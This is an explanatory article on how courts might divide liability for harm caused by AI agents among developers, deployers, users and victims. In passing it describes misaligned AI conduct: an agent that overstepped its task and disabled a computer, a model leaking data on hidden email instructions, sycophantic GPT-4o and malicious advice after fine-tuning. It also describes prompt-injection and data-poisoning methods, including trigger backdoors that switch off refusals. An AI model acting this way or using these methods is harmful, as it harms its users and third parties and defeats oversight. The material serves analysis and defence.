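# Dividing fault for harm by an AI agent: training data, design, deployment and user instructions

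## What can go wrong in an AI agent, and who controls each part?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. It can do harm directly, by deleting a company's records, committing its user to a payment or breaking into another company's computers. A chatbot usually does harm only when a person acts on what it writes.

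When an AI agent causes harm, a court may have to decide who pays. Several parties are usually involved. One company trained the underlying model, another built a product around it, a third used that product in its business, and a user typed the instruction that the agent acted on. In the United States, these disputes fall mainly under tort law, the rules on remedies for wrongful or injurious conduct, which is mostly state law and made largely by judges. Fault means conduct that fell short of what the law required and helped cause the harm. It can lie in the developer's training data or design, the setting where a business deployed the agent, or the user's instructions. If it lies in several of these, the court has to divide it.

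### How an agent turns a goal into an effect

An agent is built around a model, a large neural network that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that a company builds around it. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat interface, web access and other applications. A model needs scaffolding to delete a file or send money. Scaffolding is the code around the model that assembles its inputs, runs its tools and enforces limits.

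Suppose an office manager tells an agent to "clean up the duplicate customers" in a sales database. A typical run goes like this:

1. The scaffolding puts together one long input for the model. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer or deployer gives the model before any user speaks), the manager's request and a description of the available tools.
2. The model produces a plan and a first tool call, which is a piece of structured text. Here it might be a request to list all customers who share a name.
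3. The scaffolding reads the call, checks it against whatever limits its programmers wrote, and passes it to the database.
4. The database returns a list. The scaffolding adds the list to the model's input, and the model produces the next call.
5. The loop repeats until the model reports that the task is complete or something stops it. In one of these rounds the call is a delete command, and the records are gone.

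Several things could have gone wrong before that command, possibly all of them in the same deletion. The manager never said what counts as a duplicate. The system prompt may not have mentioned that two branches of one firm hold separate accounts. The scaffolding may have let a delete command through without requiring anyone's approval, or the agent's database login may have allowed it to delete records when the job only required flagging them. The model may have treated a father and son with the same name as one customer.

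An agent is also vulnerable through the web pages, emails and database entries it reads as it works, which strangers may have written. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides hostile instructions in this material, and the model follows them as though they came from the user.

### Developer, deployer, user and victim

The developer trains the model or builds the agent product. These are often two companies, a model developer and a product developer, and a court may have to treat them separately. The deployer is the business that runs the agent and decides what it may access. The user gives the agent its task. The victim may be the user, the deployer or someone with no connection to any of them.

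How much each party controls varies by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all of them ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only the large AI laboratories and some Chinese developers used their own models, so most product developers did not control the training of the model they built on.

Two products in the index show how differently control can be divided. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding, hosts the virtual computer the agent runs on, and requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. With HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the business customer fills in prompt templates and sets permissions. The customer also chooses whether the agent must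 ask before it acts. Approval is required by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run without it. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor its customer "fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution".

At the other extreme, one person can fill nearly every role. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote a small program that let Anthropic's Claude run commands on his computer, asked it to find and connect to a desktop computer on his home network, and walked away. The agent went on to change the desktop's system settings until the machine no longer worked. Shlegeris was the product developer, deployer, user and victim, while Anthropic supplied the model.

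### Why the agent itself cannot pay

The agent is missing from the list of parties because it cannot owe anyone damages. Only legal persons, such as human beings and companies, can have legal duties and answer a lawsuit, and AI systems are not legal persons. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood by statute, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). AI systems also lack legal personality under English law, though no statute bans it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on AI harms, as Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it. The statement does not bind judges, but it is the fullest account so far of how English law would apply. According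 to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it.

The word "agent" causes some confusion because it has different meanings in law and computer science. In law, an agent is a person who by agreement acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and can bind the principal to contracts. In computer science, an agent is any program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn against treating the two meanings as the same. They use agency law to identify problems to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority. They look to software engineering for ways to prevent these problems, because the incentives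 and penalties that discipline a human agent do not carry over to a program.

The AI Frontiers commentary argues for keeping open the option of legal personhood for AI agents. An advanced agent might cause harm on its own that no particular person or company could be faulted for, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. Corporations are not conscious either, yet they own property and pay fines. But a judgment against an agent with no assets would leave the victim uncompensated, while the companies behind the agent might escape liability. The commentary concedes that personhood is probably not warranted for today's large language models.

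### How accident investigators sort the causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers the most useful method from engineering and safety research for working out what went wrong with an agent. It sorts the causes of an incident into three groups.

System factors stay the same from one use to the next and can cause a whole class of incidents. They include the training data, feedback from people or other models during training, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to one use and consist of the task definition, the available tools and the information the agent reads. The third group, cognitive errors, covers failures in how the agent handled these inputs. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. For example, a coding agent adding payments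 to a website may overlook existing code (observation), fail to grasp that subscriptions need repeat billing (understanding), build its own card form when the payment company offers a safer one (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). These labels describe visible flaws in behaviour and do not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

The three groups form a causal chain: system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the most direct cause of the harm. The idea comes from aviation, where investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. They start with the pilot's unsafe act and work back through the conditions that preceded it, then the supervision of the crew, and finally the airline's practices.

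EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, illustrates each group. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot pass confidential data to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything. The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. A system factor was that the scaffolding caught neither the hostile input nor the harmful output. Ezell and colleagues could not determine the cognitive error from public information. Copilot may have failed to tell the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

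They also concede that the line between system and context "can sometimes blur". A reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour during training, is part of the system, but the goal it encodes comes from the task. They advise putting such a factor in whichever category best helps to find a remedy. This is sensible for an engineer but would be risky in a lawsuit, because system factors mostly point to developers and contextual factors mostly point to deployers and users. Classifying a factor differently might not change the repair, but it could shift the blame from one company to another.

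### What a victim has to prove

The commonest route to compensation is negligence, which means carelessness that causes harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out what a plaintiff, the person who sues, ordinarily has to show. Applied to the deleted customer records, the elements are these:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff some level of care. Drivers owe reasonable care to pedestrians, and doctors owe patients the standard of their profession.
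- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that level. A deployer that gave the agent permission to delete, for a job that needed no deletions, might have done so.
- **Factual cause.** The harm would not have happened but for the breach. If the manager would have approved the deletion without reading it, then a missing approval step made no difference, however careless it was to leave it out.
- **Foreseeability.** The defendant could reasonably have anticipated this kind of harm. American courts treat this as part of "proximate cause", the requirement that the link between breach and harm be direct enough.
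- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises.

The need to show damage is easy to overlook and can be a serious obstacle in agent cases. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss than for bodily injury or damaged property. An unwanted purchase or a week of lost sales is economic loss, and lawyers can dispute whether deleted data counts as property. Liability for many such losses will therefore depend on the contracts between the parties. According to Freshfields, the UK taskforce expects contract to be the main basis for allocating liability within an AI supply chain. A stranger whose computers an agent has attacked has no contract to rely on and would have to claim in tort.

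Foreseeability also tends to separate the two kinds of developer. The taskforce considers careless users and the developers of narrowly targeted applications more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. It considers the developer of a general-purpose model less likely, in most circumstances, to be liable for uses that it could not foresee. A company that sells an agent for cleaning customer databases would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the agent deleting customer records.

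### Defective products and careless employees

In a product liability claim, the plaintiff has to show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. Unlike in negligence, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the seller was careless. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists three kinds of defect in US law. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, a design defect is a danger in the intended design that a reasonable alternative would have reduced, and a warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions. The contrast with negligence is less sharp in practice, because courts often judge a design by comparing it with alternatives, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care.

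It is uncertain whether an agent counts as a product. Software has features of both goods and services, and liability for harm from a service usually depends on negligence. Gabison and Xian think that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. In England, the taskforce expects strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, to apply mainly where AI is built into a physical product. In other cases, if nobody was at fault, the loss "lies where it falls", meaning the victim bears it.

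The American rule, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, makes an employer liable for "torts committed by employees" within the scope of their employment. The employer is liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. A similar rule could treat an AI agent as a digital employee and make its deployer liable for the harm it causes. Gabison and Xian suggest that such a rule may suit the more autonomous agents.

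The UK taskforce says that current English law does not make a deployer vicariously liable for an AI agent. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *AI and liability* (2026), one party can be liable for another's wrong only if the other is a legal person who is itself liable, and an AI tool is not a legal person. The American wording supports the same conclusion, because software cannot commit a tort. But a deployer is still liable for an employee who uses an agent carelessly. It can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing an unsuitable agent (negligent selection) or failing to monitor it (negligent supervision). Some duties also cannot be delegated. The taskforce's example, as the law firm Shoosmiths relates in *New tech old law part 2*, is a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust remains liable.

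### Matching factors to parties and claims

The table lists the factors from Ezell and colleagues alongside the four sources of fault. The last column gives the claims a US plaintiff would most likely consider. A real case may well involve several rows.

| Source of fault and factor | Example | Who usually controls it | Typical legal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: data and feedback | False or poisoned data; feedback that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones | Model developer | Product defect; negligence in choosing or checking the data |
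| Design: learning methods | Training reinforces the wrong behaviour | Model developer | Design defect; negligence |
| Design: scaffolding | A filter misses hidden instructions in an email | Product developer | Design defect; negligence |
| Design or deployment: system prompt | The prompt says too little about the agent's role | Product developer, or a deployer that writes its own | Design defect against the developer; negligence against either |
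| Deployment: tools | The agent has more access than its task needs | Deployer, or the user on a personal computer | Negligence, including negligent supervision; warning defect if the developer gave poor guidance |
| Deployment: outside information | A web page contains a prompt injection | An outsider writes it; developer and deployer decide what the agent reads | Claim against the attacker; negligence or design defect against those who left the agent exposed |
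| User instructions: task definition | A vague request, or one that conflicts with the system prompt | User, sometimes with the deployer | Negligence; lower damages if the careless user is also the victim |
| No separate source: cognitive errors | The agent overlooks an error message | Nobody directly | None of its own; the error has to be traced to a row above |

The system prompt is hard to classify in this scheme. Ezell and colleagues treat it as something the developer provides, which is usually right for a consumer chatbot. But on a platform such as HubSpot's, the business customer writes part of it. An instruction such as "delete duplicates without asking" would then be a design choice if the developer wrote it and a deployment choice if the customer did.

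Cognitive errors have no separate row among the sources of fault because calling something a cognitive error doesn't identify who was responsible for it. "The agent misunderstood" may correctly describe what happened, but to decide whom to hold liable, a court also needs to know why the agent misunderstood and who could have prevented it.

### From a cause to a fault

Incident analysis and tort law have different purposes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says the main goal of incident analysis is to prevent the next incident. An investigator can therefore list every contributing factor, meaning every condition that helped cause the harm, and recommend a change to each without accusing anyone. A court has to go further. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes two of the steps, which are to break the harm down into the contributions of the components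 and then map each contribution to the parties behind it. Negligence law adds a third step, asking whether the party behind the component did less than it should have.

The second step can be harder than it looks, because one party may control several factors and several parties may share control of one. In the Shlegeris case, one person controlled the scaffolding, the access and the instructions. With ChatGPT Agent, faults in the training data and the scaffolding would both trace back to OpenAI. But a missing approval step in a HubSpot agent may reflect both a platform that allows agents to run unattended and a customer that chose to let this one do so. Staufer and colleagues worry that such layered products leave no single entity clearly responsible. That is a fair worry about prevention, since each party may wait for another to act. It is less of an obstacle in court, where a judge or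 jury can find more than one party at fault.

The third step rules out some causes altogether. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. Sometimes the lookup fails because the database limits the number of requests, and the agent gives generic advice instead. The limit is a cause of the bad advice, but such limits are common and often prudent, and whoever set it may have done nothing wrong. The better question might be why the agent did not tell the customer that the lookup had failed.

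In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have pushed the model toward flattery. The update was plainly the cause. Whether it was also a fault depends on what a careful developer would have tested before release and whether those tests would have caught the combined effect.

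Questions like that concern people's decisions more than the software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, adopts the three groups of Ezell and colleagues but argues that a proper inquiry must look further, just as aviation investigators examine the maintenance schedules and training behind a mechanical failure. Investigators might ask whether the deployer ignored warnings from tests before the launch, or whether the screen design misled the user about what the agent could do. The proposal also notes that an inquiry may lead beyond the insured company's own systems, so another company may hold the answers and the records needed to support them.

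## How does the law turn several causes into shares of liability?

When several parties are at fault, each must be given a share of the responsibility, and in the United States the jury usually decides the shares. Under California's standard jury instruction for product cases, *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* (Justia, 2009), the jury decides the plaintiff's total damages without considering who was to blame. It also assigns a percentage of responsibility to each person on the verdict form, and the percentages must total 100. The form may list people who settled before trial or whom the plaintiff never sued. A "person" can be an individual or a business, so the form has no place for an AI agent.

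Separate rules convert the percentages into payments. They determine whether a careless victim can recover anything and who bears the loss when a defendant has no money. They vary so much that the same verdict on a $100,000 loss could get the victim $90,000 in one state and nothing in another.

### What the percentages measure

The usual starting point is the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a response to the spread of comparative fault to nearly every state. A Restatement is a private organisation's summary of judge-made law. Courts often follow one but do not have to. Section 8 of the volume names two considerations for assigning percentages:

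- the nature of each person's risk-creating conduct, including awareness of the risk, indifference to it and any intent to cause the harm
- the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm

If a developer's tests showed its agent deleting records without asking, releasing the agent anyway would justify a larger share of liability than an honest oversight would. But the causal connection between the release and the harm might be weak if the developer had added an approval step to deal with the problem and the deployer switched it off, knowing why it was there.

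*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article, uses a hypothetical to show how far knowledge and intent can move the shares of liability. A user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches a second agent, which copies protected material. The developer had built CreatorBot to gather data as fast as possible, had test reports showing that it favoured infringing sources, and had added few safeguards beyond a list of known pirate sites. The article puts heavy weight on the developer's conduct and light weight on the user's. In a second version, the user knows how CreatorBot tends to behave and tells it to get around the access restrictions on a competitor's research portal. The user's conduct now carries heavy weight too, although the developer's design is no better.

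Canadian courts set the shares by comparing how far each party departed from the standard of care, not how strongly each contributed to the harm, according to UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability*, part of a Canadian torts casebook. Causation still determines whether a party gets a share at all. Judges in British Columbia use a list called the Aberdeen factors, which includes the gravity of the risk, the opportunity to prevent the damage, what one party knew or should have known about another's conduct, and the timing of the careless acts. In the court's example, reproduced in Alexi's *Factors for assessing relative degrees of fault*, the party who is careless first will usually be more at fault than a party whose carelessness results from that first act. This could count against developers, whose work comes before everyone else's, but only where their mistake led to the later one. If a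 court cannot tell the degrees of fault apart, the province's Negligence Act divides liability equally.

The American and Canadian approaches could give different results when a small lapse directly causes harm. For example, a deployer might leave a delete permission on for one afternoon, and the agent might wipe a database in that time. An American jury may assign the deployer a larger share because the loss followed so directly, while a Canadian judge would consider only how serious the lapse was.

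English statutes give judges broad discretion. Under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, the court reduces a careless victim's damages by the amount it considers "just and equitable", given the victim's share of responsibility for the damage. A 1978 statute uses the same phrase for dividing liability among defendants. British courts consider how much each party's conduct contributed to the damage as well as how much each was to blame. In *Froom v Butcher*, a seat-belt case from 1975, Lord Denning held that the court should look at the cause of the damage, not the cause of the accident. The claimant had done nothing to cause the crash but lost 20% of the damages for not wearing a belt. By the same reasoning, if an agent deleted a company's records, the company could lose part of its claim for keeping no backups, even though it did nothing to cause the deletion.

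Blame and causal effect can be separate considerations in dividing liability, as a shipping case shows. In 2002, three ships were moving through fog in the English Channel when the Kariba turned sharply to avoid the Clary and struck the Tricolor, which was overtaking it. The trial judge held the Kariba wholly liable, treating its turn as the only fault that had caused the collision. In *Otal Investments, Ltd. v. M.V. Clary* (2007), the Second Circuit held that all three ships were at fault. The Tricolor had chosen an unsafe place to overtake, and the Clary had only one man on the bridge and took avoiding action too late. American courts had generally compared only blame in maritime cases, but an international convention governed this collision, and the court read it to require comparing both blame and causal effect.

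The trial judge then averaged the two to get 63% for the Kariba, 20% for the Clary and 17% for the Tricolor, according to Midpage's *Otal Investments Ltd. v. M/V Clary* (2012). The Second Circuit upheld the division in *Otal Investments, Ltd. v. M.V. Tricolor* (2012). Like the Kariba's turn, an agent's delete command is the last event before the harm, but earlier failures may have made it likely. The Second Circuit had also told the judge to count the Clary's altered logbook towards its blame, although the alteration did not cause the collision. A company that doctored its interaction log, the time-stamped record of what an agent was told and did, might face the same treatment.

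### When the victim is partly at fault

Suppose an agent destroys $100,000 worth of a company's data. A jury finds the company 10% at fault for keeping poor backups, the developer 60% and the deployer 30%.

Under the old rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* says the rule survives in a handful of states and Washington, D.C. Vandall's *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* listed the states as Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia.

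Most states use comparative fault, which in this example reduces the victim's claim by 10%, to $90,000. The pure form has no cut-off, so a victim who was 90% at fault could still recover $10,000. Modified comparative fault works the same way until the victim's share of the fault reaches a threshold, at which point the victim recovers nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 50% and 51% as the most common thresholds. If a jury finds the victim half at fault, the victim recovers nothing under a 50% threshold but $50,000 under a 51% threshold.

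States also differ on whose fault to compare with the plaintiff's. Pennsylvania adds the defendants' shares together. Vandall describes *Elder v. Orluck*, in which the plaintiff was 25% at fault, one defendant 60% and the other 15%. The defendant at 15% argued that it owed nothing because its share was smaller than the plaintiff's, but the state supreme court rejected this. Minnesota's statute compares the plaintiff's fault with each defendant's separately.

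Whether a state compares the victim's fault with the companies' combined fault or with each company's separately could matter for AI products that several companies build in layers. A jury might find a victim with $100,000 in damages 30% at fault, the model developer 25%, the product developer 25% and the deployer 20%. Under Pennsylvania's method, the victim can claim $70,000 because the companies together were 70% at fault. In Minnesota, the victim could recover nothing because its 30% share is larger than any single company's. Each company's share is likely to be smaller when more companies are involved.

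### When a defendant cannot pay

Under the original verdict, the victim was 10% at fault, the developer 60% and the deployer 30%. In a state that allows the victim to claim $90,000, several liability means that each defendant owes only its own share, so the developer owes $60,000 and the deployer $30,000. If one of them is bankrupt, the victim does not recover that defendant's share.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $90,000 from either company. A deployer that pays all of it can sue the developer for $60,000, a claim called contribution. If one company is bankrupt and cannot pay its share, the other bears that loss instead of the victim. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a developer and a deployer can also agree by contract how to share such costs. Such a contract changes who ultimately bears the cost, but it does not limit what an outside victim can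 collect.

The Restatement sets out five schemes, which it calls tracks, and leaves the choice to each state. Two are the basic rules and three are compromises. One compromise reallocates the share of a defendant that cannot pay among the remaining parties, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. If the developer is insolvent, its $60,000 share is divided between the victim and the deployer in a ratio of 10 to 30, so the victim absorbs $15,000 and the deployer $45,000. The deployer then owes $75,000 in all.

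Another compromise imposes joint and several liability only on defendants whose share of fault reaches a threshold. The last makes defendants jointly and severally liable for economic loss, such as repair costs and lost income, but each owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. The table applies the five schemes to the example, assuming that the loss is entirely economic and that the threshold is 50%.

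| Scheme | Developer insolvent: deployer owes | Deployer insolvent: developer owes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Reallocation in proportion to fault | $75,000 | $85,714 |
| Threshold of 50% | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| By type of damage | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Critics of joint and several liability like to cite *Walt Disney World v. Wood*. A woman was hurt on a Disney race-car ride when her fiancé's car bumped into hers. The jury found her 14% at fault, the fiancé 85% and Disney 1%. By then the couple had married, and Florida law did not allow her to collect from her husband. Disney had to pay 86% of the damages, about $75,000.

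Vandall thinks the Restatement overreacted to this unusual case and favoured defendants and their insurers. He argues that the injury would not have happened if Disney had designed the ride carefully, and that Disney could assess and reduce the danger far better than a visitor could. A similar argument could support making a large AI developer pay for a bankrupt deployer, since the developer can test the agent and change its design and an outside victim cannot. But a developer whose model runs inside thousands of small companies' products has much less control than Disney had over its own ride. Under joint and several liability, a developer with a 1% share of the fault in each of many accidents could have to cover the shares of companies it has never dealt with.

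Prompt injection adds a difficulty because the victim may never identify the hacker. If a jury assigned the hacker 70% of the blame, several liability would leave the victim with at most $30,000 of a $100,000 loss. Many courts avoid this result by refusing to compare a deliberate wrong with carelessness. The Restatement also makes an exception to several liability, under which a party at fault for failing to protect the victim from that particular kind of attack must pay the attacker's share as well as its own.

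### When one party answers for another's fault

Because an employer is legally responsible for its employees' carelessness at work, an employee's percentage of fault counts as the employer's. The added percentage can cost the employer much more than that share of the damages, as it did in *Spencer v. Johnson*, a 2021 Pennsylvania case.

The Legal Intelligencer (2021) reported a case in which a trade union had provided a car to a worker, Tina Gainer Johnson. Her husband drove it while drunk and hit Keith Spencer, a pedestrian. The jury awarded Spencer $12.9 million and found the husband 36% at fault, the worker 19% and the union 45%. Under Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act, a defendant is generally liable only for its own share unless that share is at least 60%. The union would have owed about $5.8 million for its own share alone.

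The union argued that Spencer had never asked the jury to decide whether the worker was acting within the scope of her employment. Eckert Seamans' *The Superior Court of Pennsylvania's Interpretation of the Fair Share Act* explains that the appeals court decided she was. This made the union responsible for 64% of the fault (19% plus 45%), which was above the threshold, so it became liable for the full $12.9 million, including the husband's share.

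The judges added that the Fair Share Act might apply only where the plaintiff was also at fault. *The Pennsylvania Superior Court Suggests a New Limitation* (Koch, Beitz and Becker, 2021) describes this as dicta, a remark unnecessary to the decision and not binding on later courts. If later courts adopted this reading, a blameless victim could collect full damages from any defendant at fault, however small its share.

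The calculation in Spencer can apply to AI agents without new law, because employees give agents instructions. Suppose a court attributes 19% of a stranger's loss to an employee's careless instruction, 45% to the employer's decision to give the agent too much access, and 36% to the developer. In Pennsylvania, the employer could have to pay for the whole loss.

Imputed fault also counts against an employer that sues. In the customer database example from the first section, the company might sue the developer over its lost records. If the office manager's vague request was 25% of the fault and the company's own poor controls were another 30%, the company would bear 55% of the fault. A state with modified comparative fault would bar its claim, while a state with pure comparative fault would let it recover 45% of its loss.

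It is less clear what should happen to mistakes that people would put down to the agent itself. Imagine that jurors privately blame the victim for 10% of the loss, the developer's carelessness for 30%, the deployer's carelessness for 25% and the agent's own bad judgment for the remaining 35%. The agent cannot keep its 35%. Where that part goes depends on the legal category:

- **Employee.** If the law treated the agent like an employee, the deployer would take on the 35% and reach 60%. In a state with Pennsylvania's threshold, the victim could collect the full $90,000 from the deployer.
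- **Product.** If the agent is a product and the bad judgment came from a defect, the 35% belongs with the developer, which would reach 65%. The deployer would answer only for its own 25%.
- **Neither.** The jury has to spread the 35% over the three parties on the form. In proportion to their existing shares, the victim would rise to about 15%, the developer to 46% and the deployer to 38%.

The victim does worst when the agent counts as neither an employee nor a product, losing a further $5,000 or so in this example. Jurors also need not keep to these proportions, and the mock jurors Nguyen and colleagues studied often moved the agent's blame to the victim or the user. In *Spencer* the jury could assign 19% to the worker because she was a person with a duty to take care. An AI agent has no such duty, so a court would need a standard for judging its conduct before treating it as an employee.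 Treating it as a product avoids that problem, but the victim then has to prove a defect, and a bad decision by the agent does not prove one.

### Comparing a defective product with a careless person

If the agent is a product, a jury may have to compare the developer's strict liability for a defect with the carelessness of the deployer or the victim. These can seem impossible to compare, because strict liability does not depend on how badly the developer behaved.

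American courts mostly compare the product's defect with the victim's carelessness when dividing liability. California's supreme court allowed this in *Daly v. General Motors* in 1978, a case about a drunk driver who had not used the car's safety equipment. Section 17 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* also allows a court to reduce the victim's damages if the victim's conduct fell below the ordinary standard of care and combined with the defect to cause the harm. The state's general apportionment rules then determine the size of the reduction and how liability is divided among multiple defendants.

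The apportionment Restatement makes this easier by using the term "comparative responsibility". A jury can weigh how dangerous the defect was and how strongly it contributed to the harm against the other party's carelessness. In the data-loss example, the developer's 60% could be based on a defective design and the deployer's 30% on negligence, and the payment rules would stay the same.

Courts have disagreed about which kinds of carelessness should reduce damages. Some do not reduce them when a buyer failed to notice a defect, since buyers are entitled to expect a product without one. On that view, a user who skimmed an agent's plan and missed a mistake in it could still claim full damages. Others do not reduce damages when the product lacked a safety feature that would have guarded against the carelessness in question. A developer that sold an agent with no confirmation step for deletions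 could not then seek a reduction because the user had typed a hasty command. By contrast, some courts have treated misuse or modification of a product as a complete defence, which could matter to a deployer that rewrote the system prompt.

The products Restatement has no fixed exceptions of this kind. It lets the jury consider every form of carelessness by the victim and decide how much each should count. Courts therefore don't have to decide whether a hasty command is misuse or a failure to notice a defect. But the outcome is harder to predict, because one jury may reduce damages by 5% for the hasty command and another by 40%.

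## When is training data the source of fault?

An agent's bad decision does not prove that the product was defective, so the victim has to find what caused the decision. One possible cause is the model's training data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, most of it copied from the public web. In fine-tuning, the model developer or a later customer trains it further on a smaller set of examples that show how it should respond. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wrong scores can distort a model's behaviour as badly as wrong documents can, so the victim has to examine the scores too.

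### Gaps, errors and secrets

An agent may handle a case badly because its training data held few cases like it. An agent that learned to pay invoices almost entirely from American ones might read 03/04 as 4 March when a British supplier meant 3 April, and pay a month early. False data causes harm more directly. If people labelling customer records marked fathers and sons with the same name as duplicates, a model that learned from those labels will tend to merge such records.

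Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that even high-quality data can carry a society's biases. A model can also fail because it had too little data or faced a situation the data didn't cover, and each further gain in accuracy tends to cost more than the last. A gap in the data is therefore weak evidence of fault on its own. The evidence is stronger if the developer left out an obvious part of the agent's intended setting, such as British invoices when the product is sold in Britain.

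Accurate data can cause harm too. Ezell and colleagues list personal information and biological weapons design among the training data contents that can contribute to incidents. They also cite the New York Times's discovery that an OpenAI model could reproduce many of its articles. An agent with an email account could send such material to an outsider before anyone saw it. The victim would then complain that the developer should have removed the material before training.

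### Poisoned documents

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random gibberish. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger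 and normal text otherwise, while 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. This result is closer to the danger from an agent, because the backdoor switched off a safeguard. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions against reading too much into the figure of 250. The pretraining attack produced gibberish in models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

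An attacker also has to get the documents into the collection. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely this is for comments posted on other people's websites. They simulated the attack on stored copies of pages, so no real site received a planted comment. About 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that model developers use. Together, these rates mean the attack would work on about 0.13% of pages, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting.

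They also trained small models on text with planted opinions, such as a preference for one aircraft maker over its rival. The models picked up these opinions, but later ordinary fine-tuning removed much of the effect. About 40% of it remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15% in one with 709 million. Image collections may be easier targets. The 2026 survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one web image collection at about $60.

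These results make it harder for a model developer to defend itself by saying it assumed a huge data set would dilute a small amount of hostile text.

### Fine-tuning examples that spread beyond their subject

A company that fine-tunes a model on one narrow task may also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe experiments they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which every answer contained a security flaw and no answer mentioned it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including advice to a bored user to try expired medicines. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or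 hostile to human interests, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate was about 50%.

The researchers then varied the examples. Secure code did not have this effect, and the same insecure code did not have it either when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. They hypothesize that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from the answers. A reviewer who checked the code but not the requests could therefore miss what made the data harmful.

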